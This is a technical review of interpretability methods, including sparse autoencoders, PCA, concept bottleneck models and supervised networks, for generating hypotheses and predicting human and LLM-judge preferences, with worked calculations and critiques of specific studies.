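An imperfect description can predict the outcome less well than its feature does, and Proposition 3.1 in the HypotheSAEs paper limits the difference. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let D be 1 when the description fits the text, and let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation score of the description is

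S(D) = |E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]|,

the difference between the average outcome of texts that fit the description and that of texts that don't. S(Z) is the same difference for the feature. If 60% of headlines with a feature win and 30% of headlines without it win, the feature's separation is 0.30.

The mismatch between the description and the feature is

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[D = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

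Here precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. For rare features the denominator is close to 1, so δ is roughly the shortfall of the worse of the two. The proposition states that

|S(D) − S(Z)| ≤ δ,

and therefore S(D) is at least S(Z) − δ. Movva, Peng and colleagues call this a triangle inequality: if the description is close to the feature and the feature is close to the outcome, the description can't be far from the outcome.

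Suppose a feature with a separation of 0.30 is active on 5% of texts, and its description has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85. The description then fits about 4.7% of texts, so the smaller probability in the denominator is 0.95. This gives δ = 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 0.16, so the description's separation must be at least 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14.

The proof compares the texts that activate the feature with the texts that fit the description. The two groups' average outcomes can differ only because of the texts they don't share, which make up 15% of the first group and 10% of the second. Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most 0.15. The same mismatched texts are a tiny part of the remaining 95% of texts, where they shift the average by less than 0.01. The two differences therefore add up to less than 0.16.

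This is the worst case, in which the mismatched texts have the most misleading outcomes possible. If the outcome depended only on whether the feature was active, the description's separation would be about 0.27, only 10% lower than the feature's.

The bound guarantees nothing once δ exceeds the feature's separation. The median F1 of the best Yelp descriptions was 0.79. The smaller of precision and recall can't exceed F1, so δ would be at least 0.21 even if that score held for all texts. Only one of the 15 significant headline hypotheses has a separation above 0.21, so the bound would usually guarantee nothing for headline descriptions of this quality. The Yelp hypotheses have much larger separations. A difference of 2.3 stars is 0.58 once the one-to-five scale is converted to run from 0 to 1.

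High precision is also harder to achieve across a whole dataset than on a balanced sample of active texts. In the worked case, a precision of 0.90 requires that the description fit no more than 0.5% of the texts where the feature is inactive. If it fitted 2% of them, precision would fall to 0.69 and δ would rise to 0.33, which is more than the feature's separation. The F1 test would not detect this change because it leaves out inactive texts.

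The proposition covers features that are either on or off, so it doesn't apply directly to the signed activations in preference data. As a rough guide, if a description is related to the outcome only through the feature, its correlation with the outcome is the feature's correlation multiplied by the description's fidelity. A description with a fidelity of 0.9 keeps 90% of the feature's correlation with the outcome, but one with a fidelity of 0.18, which is enough to pass the significance test, keeps only 18%.

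### Good and bad descriptions of the same features

Movva, Peng and colleagues tested how much the wording matters. They had GPT-4o write ten descriptions for each of the 20 Yelp features that the lasso had selected. They then formed one set from the descriptions with the highest F1 and another from those with the lowest, and had GPT-4o-mini apply both sets to 10,000 held-out reviews.

| Set | Median F1 | R² for star ratings |
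|---|---|---|
| Best description of each feature | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Worst description of each feature | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Since the features and reviews were the same, the difference in R² came from the descriptions. For 17 of the 20 features, the description with the higher F1 was the better predictor by itself. One feature's best description, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", had an R² of 0.10, while its worst description, about the restaurant responding to a complaint, had an R² of 0.003.

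The worst set of descriptions still had 80% of the best set's R², although its median F1 was lower than the 0.67 that a description fitting every text would get. Yelp ratings are easy to predict even from bad descriptions, because almost any description of a complaint will be associated with a low rating. Bad descriptions could reduce accuracy more for an outcome with weaker and more specific causes.

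Researchers would also not normally choose the worst of ten descriptions. On 100 Yelp features, F1 was 0.04 lower on average with a single description than with the best of three, and only 0.01 higher with the best of five. How the researchers presented the examples mattered just as much. F1 fell by 0.06 when they gave GPT-4o one list of texts sorted by activation instead of separate groups of high and weak examples, and by 0.03 when they gave it ten texts instead of 20. Giving it 50 made no difference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't help, though the researchers expected that newer reasoning models might do better.

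### Where the accuracy goes

Movva, Peng and colleagues compared the accuracy lost by putting features into words with the accuracy lost at other steps. They measured predictive accuracy with the original embeddings, all SAE features, the 20 features that the lasso kept, and yes-or-no marks for the descriptions of those 20 features. The largest loss came at a different step in each dataset.

On headlines, replacing the 1,536 numbers of the embedding with 288 SAE features lowered the AUC by 0.08, before any features were selected or named. This is a large loss, given that the final descriptions beat chance by only 0.19. The SAE had only about 14,000 headlines to learn from.

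On Yelp, the SAE and the lasso kept most of the predictive power, and R² fell by 0.06 when descriptions replaced the features in the last step. The descriptions may have been inaccurate, or GPT-4o-mini may have applied them wrongly. The marks are also only "yes" or "no", so a review that mentions slow service once gets the same mark as one that complains about it for three paragraphs, even though the feature's activation can differ between them.

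On congressional speeches, only the cut to 20 features lowered the AUC; putting the features into words did not. The descriptions may still have matched the features imperfectly, because a checker that reads the full speech can find a concept where the feature failed to activate, and this gain could offset losses elsewhere.

The step where accuracy drops suggests what to change. If the SAE predicts much worse than the embeddings, it may need more data or more features. If the lasso causes the loss, the researcher can keep more features, though the list to read will be longer. Better descriptions or a better checker are needed only if the loss occurs at the last step.

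The two preference studies calculate their AUCs from the features' activations rather than from ratings based on the descriptions, so the AUCs leave out any accuracy lost in putting the features into words. A person who had only the descriptions might predict the choices less well.

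## Features learned from the labels

A supervised network learns its features from the labels, and researchers read them from one of its inner layers. If that layer is narrow, say 32 numbers wide, it forms a bottleneck, and everything the network uses for its prediction has to pass through it.

### The pairwise loss

For preference data, the network can score each response separately. It turns a prompt p and a response r into an inner layer h(p, r), then adds up the numbers in that layer with weights w:

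s(p, r) = w · h(p, r).

If annotators chose r_c and rejected r_r, the loss for that pair is

L = −log σ(d), where d = s(p, r_c) − s(p, r_r).

This is the usual loss for reward models. The sigmoid σ turns the score difference into a predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the loss, which suits labels that only compare two responses to the same prompt.

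### Bending and combining the inputs

Suppose annotators want a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. Let x be 1 if A refuses and B complies, and −1 if it is the other way round. Let q be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If the four cases are equally common, x alone says nothing about the winner, since A wins half the time whether it refuses or complies. A logistic regression on x and q does no better than guessing. Two neurons with a ReLU step solve the problem:

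| Request | Who refuses | ReLU(x + 2q − 2) | ReLU(−x − 2q) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A | 1 | 0 | A |
| Harmful | B | 0 | 0 | B |
| Harmless | A | 0 | 0 | B |
| Harmless | B | 0 | 1 | A |

A wins exactly when the two neurons add up to 1. PCA can't produce such features because its components are weighted sums of the inputs.

A supervised network can also drop information irrelevant to the label, such as units of measurement, so it can use all 32 features for prediction.

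The drawback is the need for labels. Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture for economists, that every step of training a predictor uses labelled examples, whereas an SAE needs them only for the final selection.

### Why only one direction matters

These features may be hard to read because the final step uses only one direction of the inner layer, so any change to h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. For example, if h has two numbers and w is (1, 1), responses with h = (3, 1) and h = (1, 3) both score 4. The loss is therefore the same whether one number measures compliance and the other formatting, or each measures a mix of both.

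We can see the same thing in the gradient, which determines how training changes the network. For the chosen response it is

∂L/∂h = −(1 − σ(d)) w,

and for the rejected response it has the opposite sign. Training moves against the gradient, so every pair pushes the chosen response's h along w and the rejected response's h the other way. Pairs differ only in how hard they push: 0.18 times w when the difference is 1.5, and 0.82 times w when it is −1.5. No pair pushes h towards a separate direction for compliance or formatting.

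The direction w has a meaning, but it is too general to be helpful. Its highest-scoring examples might include a correct proof, a kind reply and a well-judged refusal. A language model asked what they share might write "gives the better answer", which doesn't explain what makes each answer better.

This explanation still needs testing, and it has gaps. The other directions still contain whatever the network's starting weights and earlier layers put there. Individual neurons can also specialize. The two in the table have clear meanings: "A refuses a harmful request" and "A complies with a harmless one". But another layer could merge them into "A responds appropriately" without raising the loss.

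One test would be to train the same network on several outcomes at once, such as separate ratings of accuracy, tone and length. The final step would then use several directions, and more features should be readable. Another would be to remove the direction w from the inner layer and count the readable features that remain.

The evidence is indirect. Wedgwood and colleagues found few readable features in a network trained on LLM judges' choices, but they didn't test why. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025) compared two image models, one trained on volunteers' descriptions of galaxies and one without labels. The researchers fitted a Matryoshka SAE to each model and correlated its features with the volunteers' answers. In the supervised model, typical correlations fell from about 0.3 for the first 64 features to about 0.1 for the last group. In the model trained without labels,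 correlations were moderately high in every group.

One would expect this pattern if supervision organized only a few directions. However, the volunteers answered several questions about each galaxy, so the model had more than one outcome to predict. A feature could also be readable despite a low correlation with their answers, because it could match something they weren't asked about.

In a related early experiment, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-70m, to write positive film reviews, and had GPT-4 describe 50 of its SAE features. Of these, 21 concerned opinions about films, compared with 13 in the original model. The researchers call the result inconclusive. They suspect that even 13 is too many, because GPT-4 based its descriptions on film reviews and may have described features for negative opinions in general as features for opinions about films.

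### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models avoid anonymous neurons by giving each one a concept before training starts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls the part that predicts the concepts the encoder and the part that uses them the classifier head. The design that Koh and colleagues made well known in 2020 requires training examples with a label for every concept as well as for the outcome. In the joint version, training minimizes

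outcome loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

Each neuron now has its own target, so training pushes different neurons towards different attributes. But the researchers have to know the concepts in advance and pay people to label them.

Even then, a neuron may encode more than the concept it is named after, which is called information leakage. Suppose a neuron is trained to predict whether a response is polite. The network could output 0.95 for long polite responses and 0.85 for short ones. Both values count as "polite", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the head can also use them to infer the length. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because it helps to predict the class "male".

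*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, the predicted concept has more information about the outcome than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity tells us about another. In inter-concept leakage, a neuron contains extra information about a different concept. The polite neuron has task leakage if length helps to predict the winner, and inter-concept leakage if length is another concept on the list.

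The simplest fix is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before the head uses it. Rounding turns both 0.95 and 0.85 into 1, which removes the information about length. If length matters to annotators and isn't on the list of concepts, accuracy falls.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this richer representation tends to increase leakage and may make the model less interpretable than the original design. In a small comparison with one training run per model, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found task leakage of 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show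 that a model relies on its concepts.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single layer of concepts in an ordinary bottleneck with a tree of decisions, each using its own small set of concepts. This makes it harder to predict well with random concepts, because a tree with m decisions needs about m times as many as an ordinary bottleneck to keep the classes separable.

Some researchers would accept leakage to keep accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that several models let the head use an unrestricted representation of the input alongside the concepts, and that their accuracy can drop substantially without that representation. The named concepts explain only part of such a model's prediction.

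### Replacing neurons with descriptions

NLParam trains a network with a bottleneck to predict the outcome, without needing a list of concepts. A language model then describes each neuron from the texts that activate it most. A language model also marks which training texts fit each description, and these yes-or-no marks replace the neuron's activations. To refine the descriptions one at a time, the method retrains a neuron to predict what the other descriptions miss, describes it again, and keeps the new description if it improves the prediction.

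The final prediction uses only the marks, so it can't depend on extra information in a neuron's exact value. The refinement also makes each neuron contribute something the others don't, which the pairwise loss alone does not do. But the first step still depends on describing neurons that weren't trained to be describable. When a description misses most of the information in a neuron, the prediction loses that information. This may be part of the reason NLParam found fewer significant hypotheses than HypotheSAEs.

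### A sparse autoencoder inside a reward model

SARM, presented by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, fixes the features before training on preferences begins. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text and no preference labels. They then removed the layers above it, attached the SAE's encoder and added a linear score:

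s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter model, M is 65,536, and 192 features are active at a time. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the weights w and the remaining lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the pairwise loss. Anyone can then split a response's score into the contributions of its active features.

SARM was tested on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models pick the best answers. One of its six parts, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

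| Model | Overall | Ties | Average of the other five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.5 | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 85.4 | 69.7 |
| SARM-4B, SAE trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| SARM-4B, random encoder | 68.4 | 64.9 | 69.1 |

SARM-4B had the highest overall score in the comparison, which included several larger models from 2024 and 2025. Its lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes mostly from Ties. The competitors' scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard, and those models differ from SARM in size, training data and method. Measuring the SAE's effect would require a comparison with the same shortened Llama model with an ordinary scoring layer on top, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. The trained SAE does help compared with a random encoder with the same number of parameters,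 which scored 5.2 points lower overall.

Sparsity cost little. In the smaller SARM, cutting the active features from 144 to 48 lowered the overall score only from 62.5 to 62.0.

The evidence for readability is much weaker. GPT-4o read the texts that activated a feature, wrote a description and rated the consistency of those same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers did not test the descriptions on other examples. Some of the published labels look doubtful. The feature labelled "Ethical considerations" was active on a sentence inviting the user to ask more questions. A sentence about reusable code appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice", and the second label is hardly more informative than "better answer".

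The SAE may have had such broad features from the start, or preference training may have produced them. Freezing the encoder fixes each feature's direction, but training the lower layers can change which texts activate it. For example, a feature that responded to apologies could come to respond to any answer that annotators like. Comparing descriptions of the same features from before and after preference training would show whether this happens. The researchers acknowledge in the 2025 preprint that some features may have unclear meanings and need further work.

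They also changed the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Because the score is a sum, changing one weight can't affect responses where the feature is inactive, so the feature must have been active mainly on the intended responses. This is some evidence that it tracks a kind of safe answer.

### A preference model built from selected directions

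*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses preference labels to select features from an existing SAE, without changing the features or the language model. The researchers ran each prompt and response through Gemma-2-9B and the SAE, using the last token. They counted how often each feature was active on preferred and on rejected responses, then kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones.

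SparseRM takes the inner product of Gemma's hidden state with each feature's decoder column, rather than using the features' activations, and feeds the 256 results into a small network with 512 hidden neurons. The researchers trained this network on about 1,000 pairs for each of three tasks: choosing safer responses (SafeRLHF), choosing better responses to hostile prompts (Red-Teaming) and choosing true answers (TruthfulQA). The table compares its accuracy with that of networks given other inputs. Guessing would score 50%.

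| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| SAE activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions are almost as accurate as the whole hidden state. Random directions, which nobody could name, also do well, as the random concepts did in *VLG-CBM*. They keep 93–97% of the selected directions' gain over guessing. The SAE activations, which people do describe, are the least accurate input on one task and about as accurate as the random directions on the others.

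Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned four established reward models on the same amount of data. SparseRM was more accurate than all four on TruthfulQA and most of them on the other tasks, with less than 1% as many trained parameters. The pairwise comparison mattered more than the choice of directions. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points when they trained the network to label each response separately as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

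Liu and colleagues then used SparseRM to filter the training data for a chatbot. The chatbot scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than with a filter based on the whole hidden state. They suggest that the selected directions generalize better to text the model generates itself. The differences are small, though, and each figure is from the best of five rounds of training.

To check readability, the researchers looked up the ten most prominent TruthfulQA features on Neuronpedia and judged four to be directly relevant. Their descriptions were untrue remarks, disagreement, joking and concluding statements, the last of which has no obvious link to truth. The researchers didn't test the descriptions. Neuronpedia also describes the texts on which a feature is active, but the model's inputs are inner products, which are rarely zero and can be large on texts where the feature is inactive. The small network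 then combines all 256 inputs nonlinearly, so no single weight shows how much "untrue remarks" counts against an answer.

### Guiding a sparse autoencoder with labels

Another approach is to use the labels while training the SAE itself. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, assign features to classes as part of training. Their loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + γL_aux − μs,

where L_aux discourages dead features and s is the share of an image's active features that are assigned to the image's class. If a photograph of a Siamese cat activates 40 features and 30 of them belong to "Siamese cat", s is 0.75. Training can raise s by changing which features are active or by changing the assignments. The total number of assignments is fixed, so it can't simply assign every feature to every class, but classes can share features.

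The reconstruction error term preserves information that isn't needed to distinguish the classes, much as the second term does in LSPCA. On embeddings of photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Stępień and colleagues found that the learned assignments agreed closely with those estimated afterwards from held-out images.

Assigning a feature to a class doesn't show what the feature responds to within that class. A feature assigned to Siamese cats might respond to blue eyes or dark ears. With preference data, the method would have only two classes, "A wins" and "B wins". Sorting features into those classes adds little, since the sign of a regression coefficient already sorts them.

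In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) instead supervise the features with named concepts. They tested the method on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and could reconstruct images that combined concepts in ways not seen in training. As with a concept bottleneck, researchers must already know the concepts.

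### Naming what a predictor saw in faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied the predictor's output, the one direction that training shapes, rather than trying to read the inner layer. According to Dell and Rambachan, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would detain the defendant before trial. Known facial features left about 78% of the photograph's predictive signal unexplained.

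To find out what else the network used, the researchers made pairs of faces that differed mainly in the predicted risk of detention. Changing the pixels in the direction that raises the prediction fastest produces an image that no longer looks like a face. They therefore used a generative model g, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face, and changed z instead:

z′ = z + η∇r(g(z)),

where r is the predicted risk and η sets the size of the step. When they tried the same procedure with a network that predicted age, the faces grew older, as they should.

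People who compared the pairs of faces noticed that those with a lower predicted risk looked better groomed. New raters then scored real photographs for grooming. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters, more than the 4.8-point difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences.

The researchers then altered the faces again in a direction unrelated to grooming. People noticed that defendants with heavier faces had a lower predicted risk. The difference in actual detention rates between the top and bottom quarters was 7 percentage points. So a single score can combine several attributes, and researchers can name them one at a time by holding constant those already named.

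Grooming, heaviness and all the previously known facial features together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Grooming and heaviness correlate with detention, but judges may not have reacted to them directly.

Altering text in this way is harder. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example of researchers steering a language model along a trained predictor to generate hypotheses. To ask a language model to rewrite a text, the researcher would have to describe the change, which is what they want to discover.

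Baron and colleagues (2026) compared real notes written by child protection investigators in Michigan. They trained a predictor on the notes to estimate whether the agency would open a case. They then grouped cases that had similar risk according to administrative records, and used a language model to compare the notes with the highest and lowest predictions in each group. This produced five themes, including corroborated injury and evidence of adequate care. On held-out notes, predicting from these themes gave about 84% of the improvement over chance that predicting from the notes' embeddings gave.

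That is a far larger share than in the mug-shot study, but the task was easier to put into words. Investigators write down their evidence for or against opening a case, so themes such as "corroborated harm" nearly restate the reasons for the decision. Preference labels have no such notes, so the reasons for them have to be inferred from the two answers.

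## Five methods compared on the judgements of language models

Wedgwood and colleagues ran PCA, SAEs, the lasso and supervised networks on the same pairs of responses, with the same number of features and the same readability test. Each method predicted the choices of three LLM judges: OpenAI's gpt-5.1, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.5 and Google's gemini-3-flash-preview. The supervised networks predicted those choices much better than the other methods, but few of their features were readable.

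### The pairs and the judges

The 27,734 pairs come from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, three collections of human preferences. The researchers kept only English conversations, the first turn of each conversation and one row per prompt. They also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as calculations and definitions, because a judge's choice on those prompts would depend mostly on which response was right. The results therefore apply to requests for advice, opinions and creative writing.

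Each judge chose one response from every pair, and the order of the two responses was random.

| | gpt-5.1 | claude-sonnet-4.5 | gemini-3-flash-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human choice | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Average agreement with the other judges | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Chose the second response | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

If each judge departed from the human choice at random on 30% of pairs, two judges would agree on only 58% of all pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). They agree on about 82%, so they must share something that the human labels lack. The judges may agree on what most people would choose, while a single person's choice is noisy. They may also share biases.

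Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that agreement rates can't separate these explanations. They compared five LLM judges with three human raters per item, on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective measures, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. On a third measure, whether the answer met verifiable requirements, the figure was 88%. Shared biases are therefore a plausible part of the explanation here too, especially since Wedgwood and colleagues removed the verifiable questions. But Wedgwood and colleagues had no second human label for each pair, so we don't know how far 70% falls below the agreement between two people.

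All three judges favoured the second response. A judge that ignored the order would choose it half the time. Claude chose it 61.2% of the time and the first response 38.8%. If Claude's answers don't vary from one run to the next, then on at least 22% of pairs, the difference between the two rates, it would choose whichever response came second, even if the two were swapped. The same calculation gives at least 6% for gpt-5.1 and 4% for Gemini. Presenting each pair in both orders would identify these pairs.

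Position bias also occurs in newer, stronger models, though it can be much smaller. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a position-bias score of 9.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

This bias doesn't necessarily make a judge harder to predict. If Claude chooses the second response mainly when the two are about equally good, its bias moves the cutoff between "A wins" and "B wins" without changing how the pairs rank. AUC depends only on the ranking. That would fit the results below, where Claude's choices are no harder to predict than gpt-5.1's.

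### Five sets of 32 features

All five methods start from the same embeddings, with 1,536 numbers per text, and each produces 32 features:

- PCA: the first 32 components of the embedding differences.
- SAE: an SAE with 32 features, trained on the embedding differences with the settings that Movva and colleagues used.
- SAE plus lasso: an SAE with 128 features, from which a lasso keeps the 32 that best predict the judge's choices.
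- Supervised PCA: the 32 components of an inner layer of a network trained on the judge's choices.
- Supervised SAE: an SAE with 32 features, trained on that same inner layer.

A single SAE covers all three datasets, whereas Movva and colleagues trained one per dataset. They found that responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and refusal, while those in Community Alignment differ more in subject, such as luxury or budget travel. 32 features may be too few for data this varied.

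The supervised network scores each response separately. If p is the embedding of the prompt and r is the embedding of the response, its input is

φ(p, r) = [p; r; p ⊙ r; |p − r|],

where ⊙ multiplies the two embeddings position by position. If a position holds 0.4 in the prompt and 0.5 in the response, the product is 0.20 and the absolute difference is 0.10. The four parts together have 6,144 numbers. The products add up to the inner product of the two embeddings, a common measure of how similar two texts are, so the network can easily learn whether a judge favours responses that stay close to the prompt.

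The input passes through layers of 512, 128 and 32 numbers. The first two layers apply GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and each number in the third is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the second. A final weighted sum turns the 32 numbers into a score, and training uses the pairwise loss on the difference between the two responses' scores. The researchers trained on 80% of the pairs and stopped when the loss on the other 20% had not improved for five passes through the data.

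Because the inner layer has 32 numbers, PCA with 32 components only rotates it. The AUC of supervised PCA therefore mainly reflects what the network learned, and PCA affects only how readable the features are.

For every method, gpt-5.1 wrote the descriptions and a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, checked them. A feature counted as readable if its description passed the permutation test.

### Readable features and AUC

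The three methods that use a judge's choices produce a different set of features for each judge, so their readable features are given as a range across judges.

| Method | Readable features (of 32) | AUC, gpt-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE plus lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
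| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The SAE produced 4.5 times as many readable features as PCA on the embedding differences, and its AUC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower. With about 5,500 test pairs, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.007, so gaps this small could be due to chance. The SAE's AUC was lower for all three judges, but they labelled the same pairs and mostly agreed, so the three results are far from independent.

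Wedgwood and colleagues report that supervised methods were up to 138% more predictive than the best unsupervised ones. This figure compares gains over chance for gpt-5.1:

(0.81 − 0.63) / (0.63 − 0.50) = 0.18 / 0.13 = 138%.

The same calculation gives about 112% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. The supervised AUC exceeded the unsupervised AUC by 0.17 or 0.18 for every judge, so the percentage varies mainly because the unsupervised features predicted gpt-5.1 worst. It is also sensitive to rounding, since AUCs that round to 0.81 and 0.63 could give 126% to 152%. A steadier summary is that the best unsupervised features achieved 42% to 50% of the supervised features' gain over chance.

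The supervised SAE had only 4 to 6 readable features, so an SAE doesn't make every input readable. Using an SAE helped a great deal on the embedding differences but little on the network's inner layer, perhaps because the network had already discarded or blended the differences that an SAE would need to separate. Training an SAE on the network's 512-number layer would test this, since less should have been lost by that layer.

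The lasso barely helped prediction. Choosing 32 features from 128 raised the AUC by 0.01 or 0.02 over the smaller SAE, and fewer of the chosen features were readable. In an experiment on human preference data, Movva and colleagues found that the share of features that were both readable and distinct from one another fell from 39.3% in SAEs with 32 features to 29.2% in SAEs with 128. At 29.2%, a random choice of 32 features would include about nine, close to the bottom of the lasso's range. (Another table in their paper implies 56% for SAEs with 32 features, so the fall is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

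The larger SAE still had more readable features in total. On Community Alignment, it had 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 in the smaller SAE. A lasso restricted to those 72 could have returned 32 readable features, but this would have required describing and testing all 128 features before selecting any.

The range of 7 to 17 is surprising, even more so because the judges agree on 82% of pairs. If all three lists came from the same 128 features and each feature had one description and one test, the lists with 7 and 17 readable features must differ in at least ten features. The lasso may have chosen arbitrarily among correlated features. Or the same feature may pass the test in one run and fail in another, which would make the other counts in the table uncertain too. Wedgwood and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

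### The same gap in readability on human preferences

Movva and colleagues made a similar comparison on seven datasets of human preferences. They replaced the SAE with PCA, or with the 32 dimensions of the embedding difference that varied most, and described and tested the features the same way. The table gives averages over the seven datasets. Fidelity is the correlation between a feature's activations and the checker's marks.

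| Features | Mean fidelity | Readable (of 32) | Readable and distinct (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding positions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE and PCA counts are close to Wedgwood and colleagues' 18 and 4, although Movva and colleagues' test puts PCA at a disadvantage. They test each description on pairs where the feature is nonzero. An SAE feature is zero on most pairs, so its test includes only pairs that differ noticeably on that feature. A principal component is almost never exactly zero, so its test includes many pairs where it is weak and its description is hard to check. Wedgwood and colleagues test every method on large activations, which removes much of this disadvantage, but PCA still produced only four readable features.

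The result for embedding positions is harder to explain, because each position mixes many contrasts and yet more than a third passed. Their mean fidelity was only slightly above the roughly 0.18 needed for significance, so many of the passing descriptions probably fit loosely. A position may partly track a large, familiar contrast such as refusal, while later principal components must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones and may be left with contrasts that are harder to name. Movva and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the readable positions can't all have tracked the same contrast, because most had distinct descriptions.

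The two studies are not fully independent, because Wedgwood and colleagues borrowed the SAE design and the prompt for describing features. Still, the gap between SAEs and PCA appears with both human and LLM labels, and in both teams' results.

### Why the supervised features predict better

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude from the supervised methods' higher AUC that the relation between embedding differences and judges' choices is strongly nonlinear. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because the supervised features differ from the others in several ways. The network uses the labels to form its features, can use every position of the embeddings, receives the prompt, and can transform and combine its inputs nonlinearly.

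The number of inputs alone could make a large difference. The regression on principal components receives only 32 numbers per pair, and the dropped components may contain much of what predicts the choice. An ordinary logistic regression on all 1,536 numbers might do much better than 0.63 without any nonlinearity.

The paper mentions a logistic regression on the same 6,144 inputs as the network but gives no AUC for it, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the network's nonlinear layers. They would add almost nothing if the regression reached 0.80 for gpt-5.1, and would account for most of the gap if it reached 0.65.

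The prompt probably contributes less, at least in a linear model. Such a model subtracts one response's score from the other's, which cancels the prompt's own embedding because it is the same for both. Only the products and absolute differences can add information about the prompt. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine prompt and response to a regression on human choices, the average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, where the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

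A nonlinear network could use the prompt more fully, for instance by favouring refusals only when the request is harmful. Training the same network without the prompt would show how much the prompt contributes, and replacing the network's hidden layers with a single weighted sum would show how much nonlinearity contributes.

### Whether the test pairs were new to the network

The supervised methods first train a network on a judge's choices, then train a logistic regression to predict those choices from the network's features. Wedgwood and colleagues describe an 80/20 split into training and test pairs for each model, but they don't say whether the two splits are the same.

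If the network and the regression used different random splits, about 80% of the regression's test pairs (about 4,400 of 5,500) were in the network's training set. The network has about 3.2 million weights and only about 22,000 training pairs, so it could partly memorize the labels despite the precautions against overfitting. Its inner layer would then carry information about those labels into the regression's test, and the AUC would be too high.

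Suppose, for illustration, that the AUC is 0.84 on pairs the network trained on and 0.70 on new pairs. If 80% of the test pairs came from the training set, the overall AUC would be about 0.81. On new pairs, the supervised features' advantage over PCA for gpt-5.1 would be 0.07 rather than the reported 0.18.

This problem disappears if both models used the same split, but a smaller one remains. The researchers used the network's held-out pairs to decide when to stop training, which makes the result on those pairs slightly optimistic.

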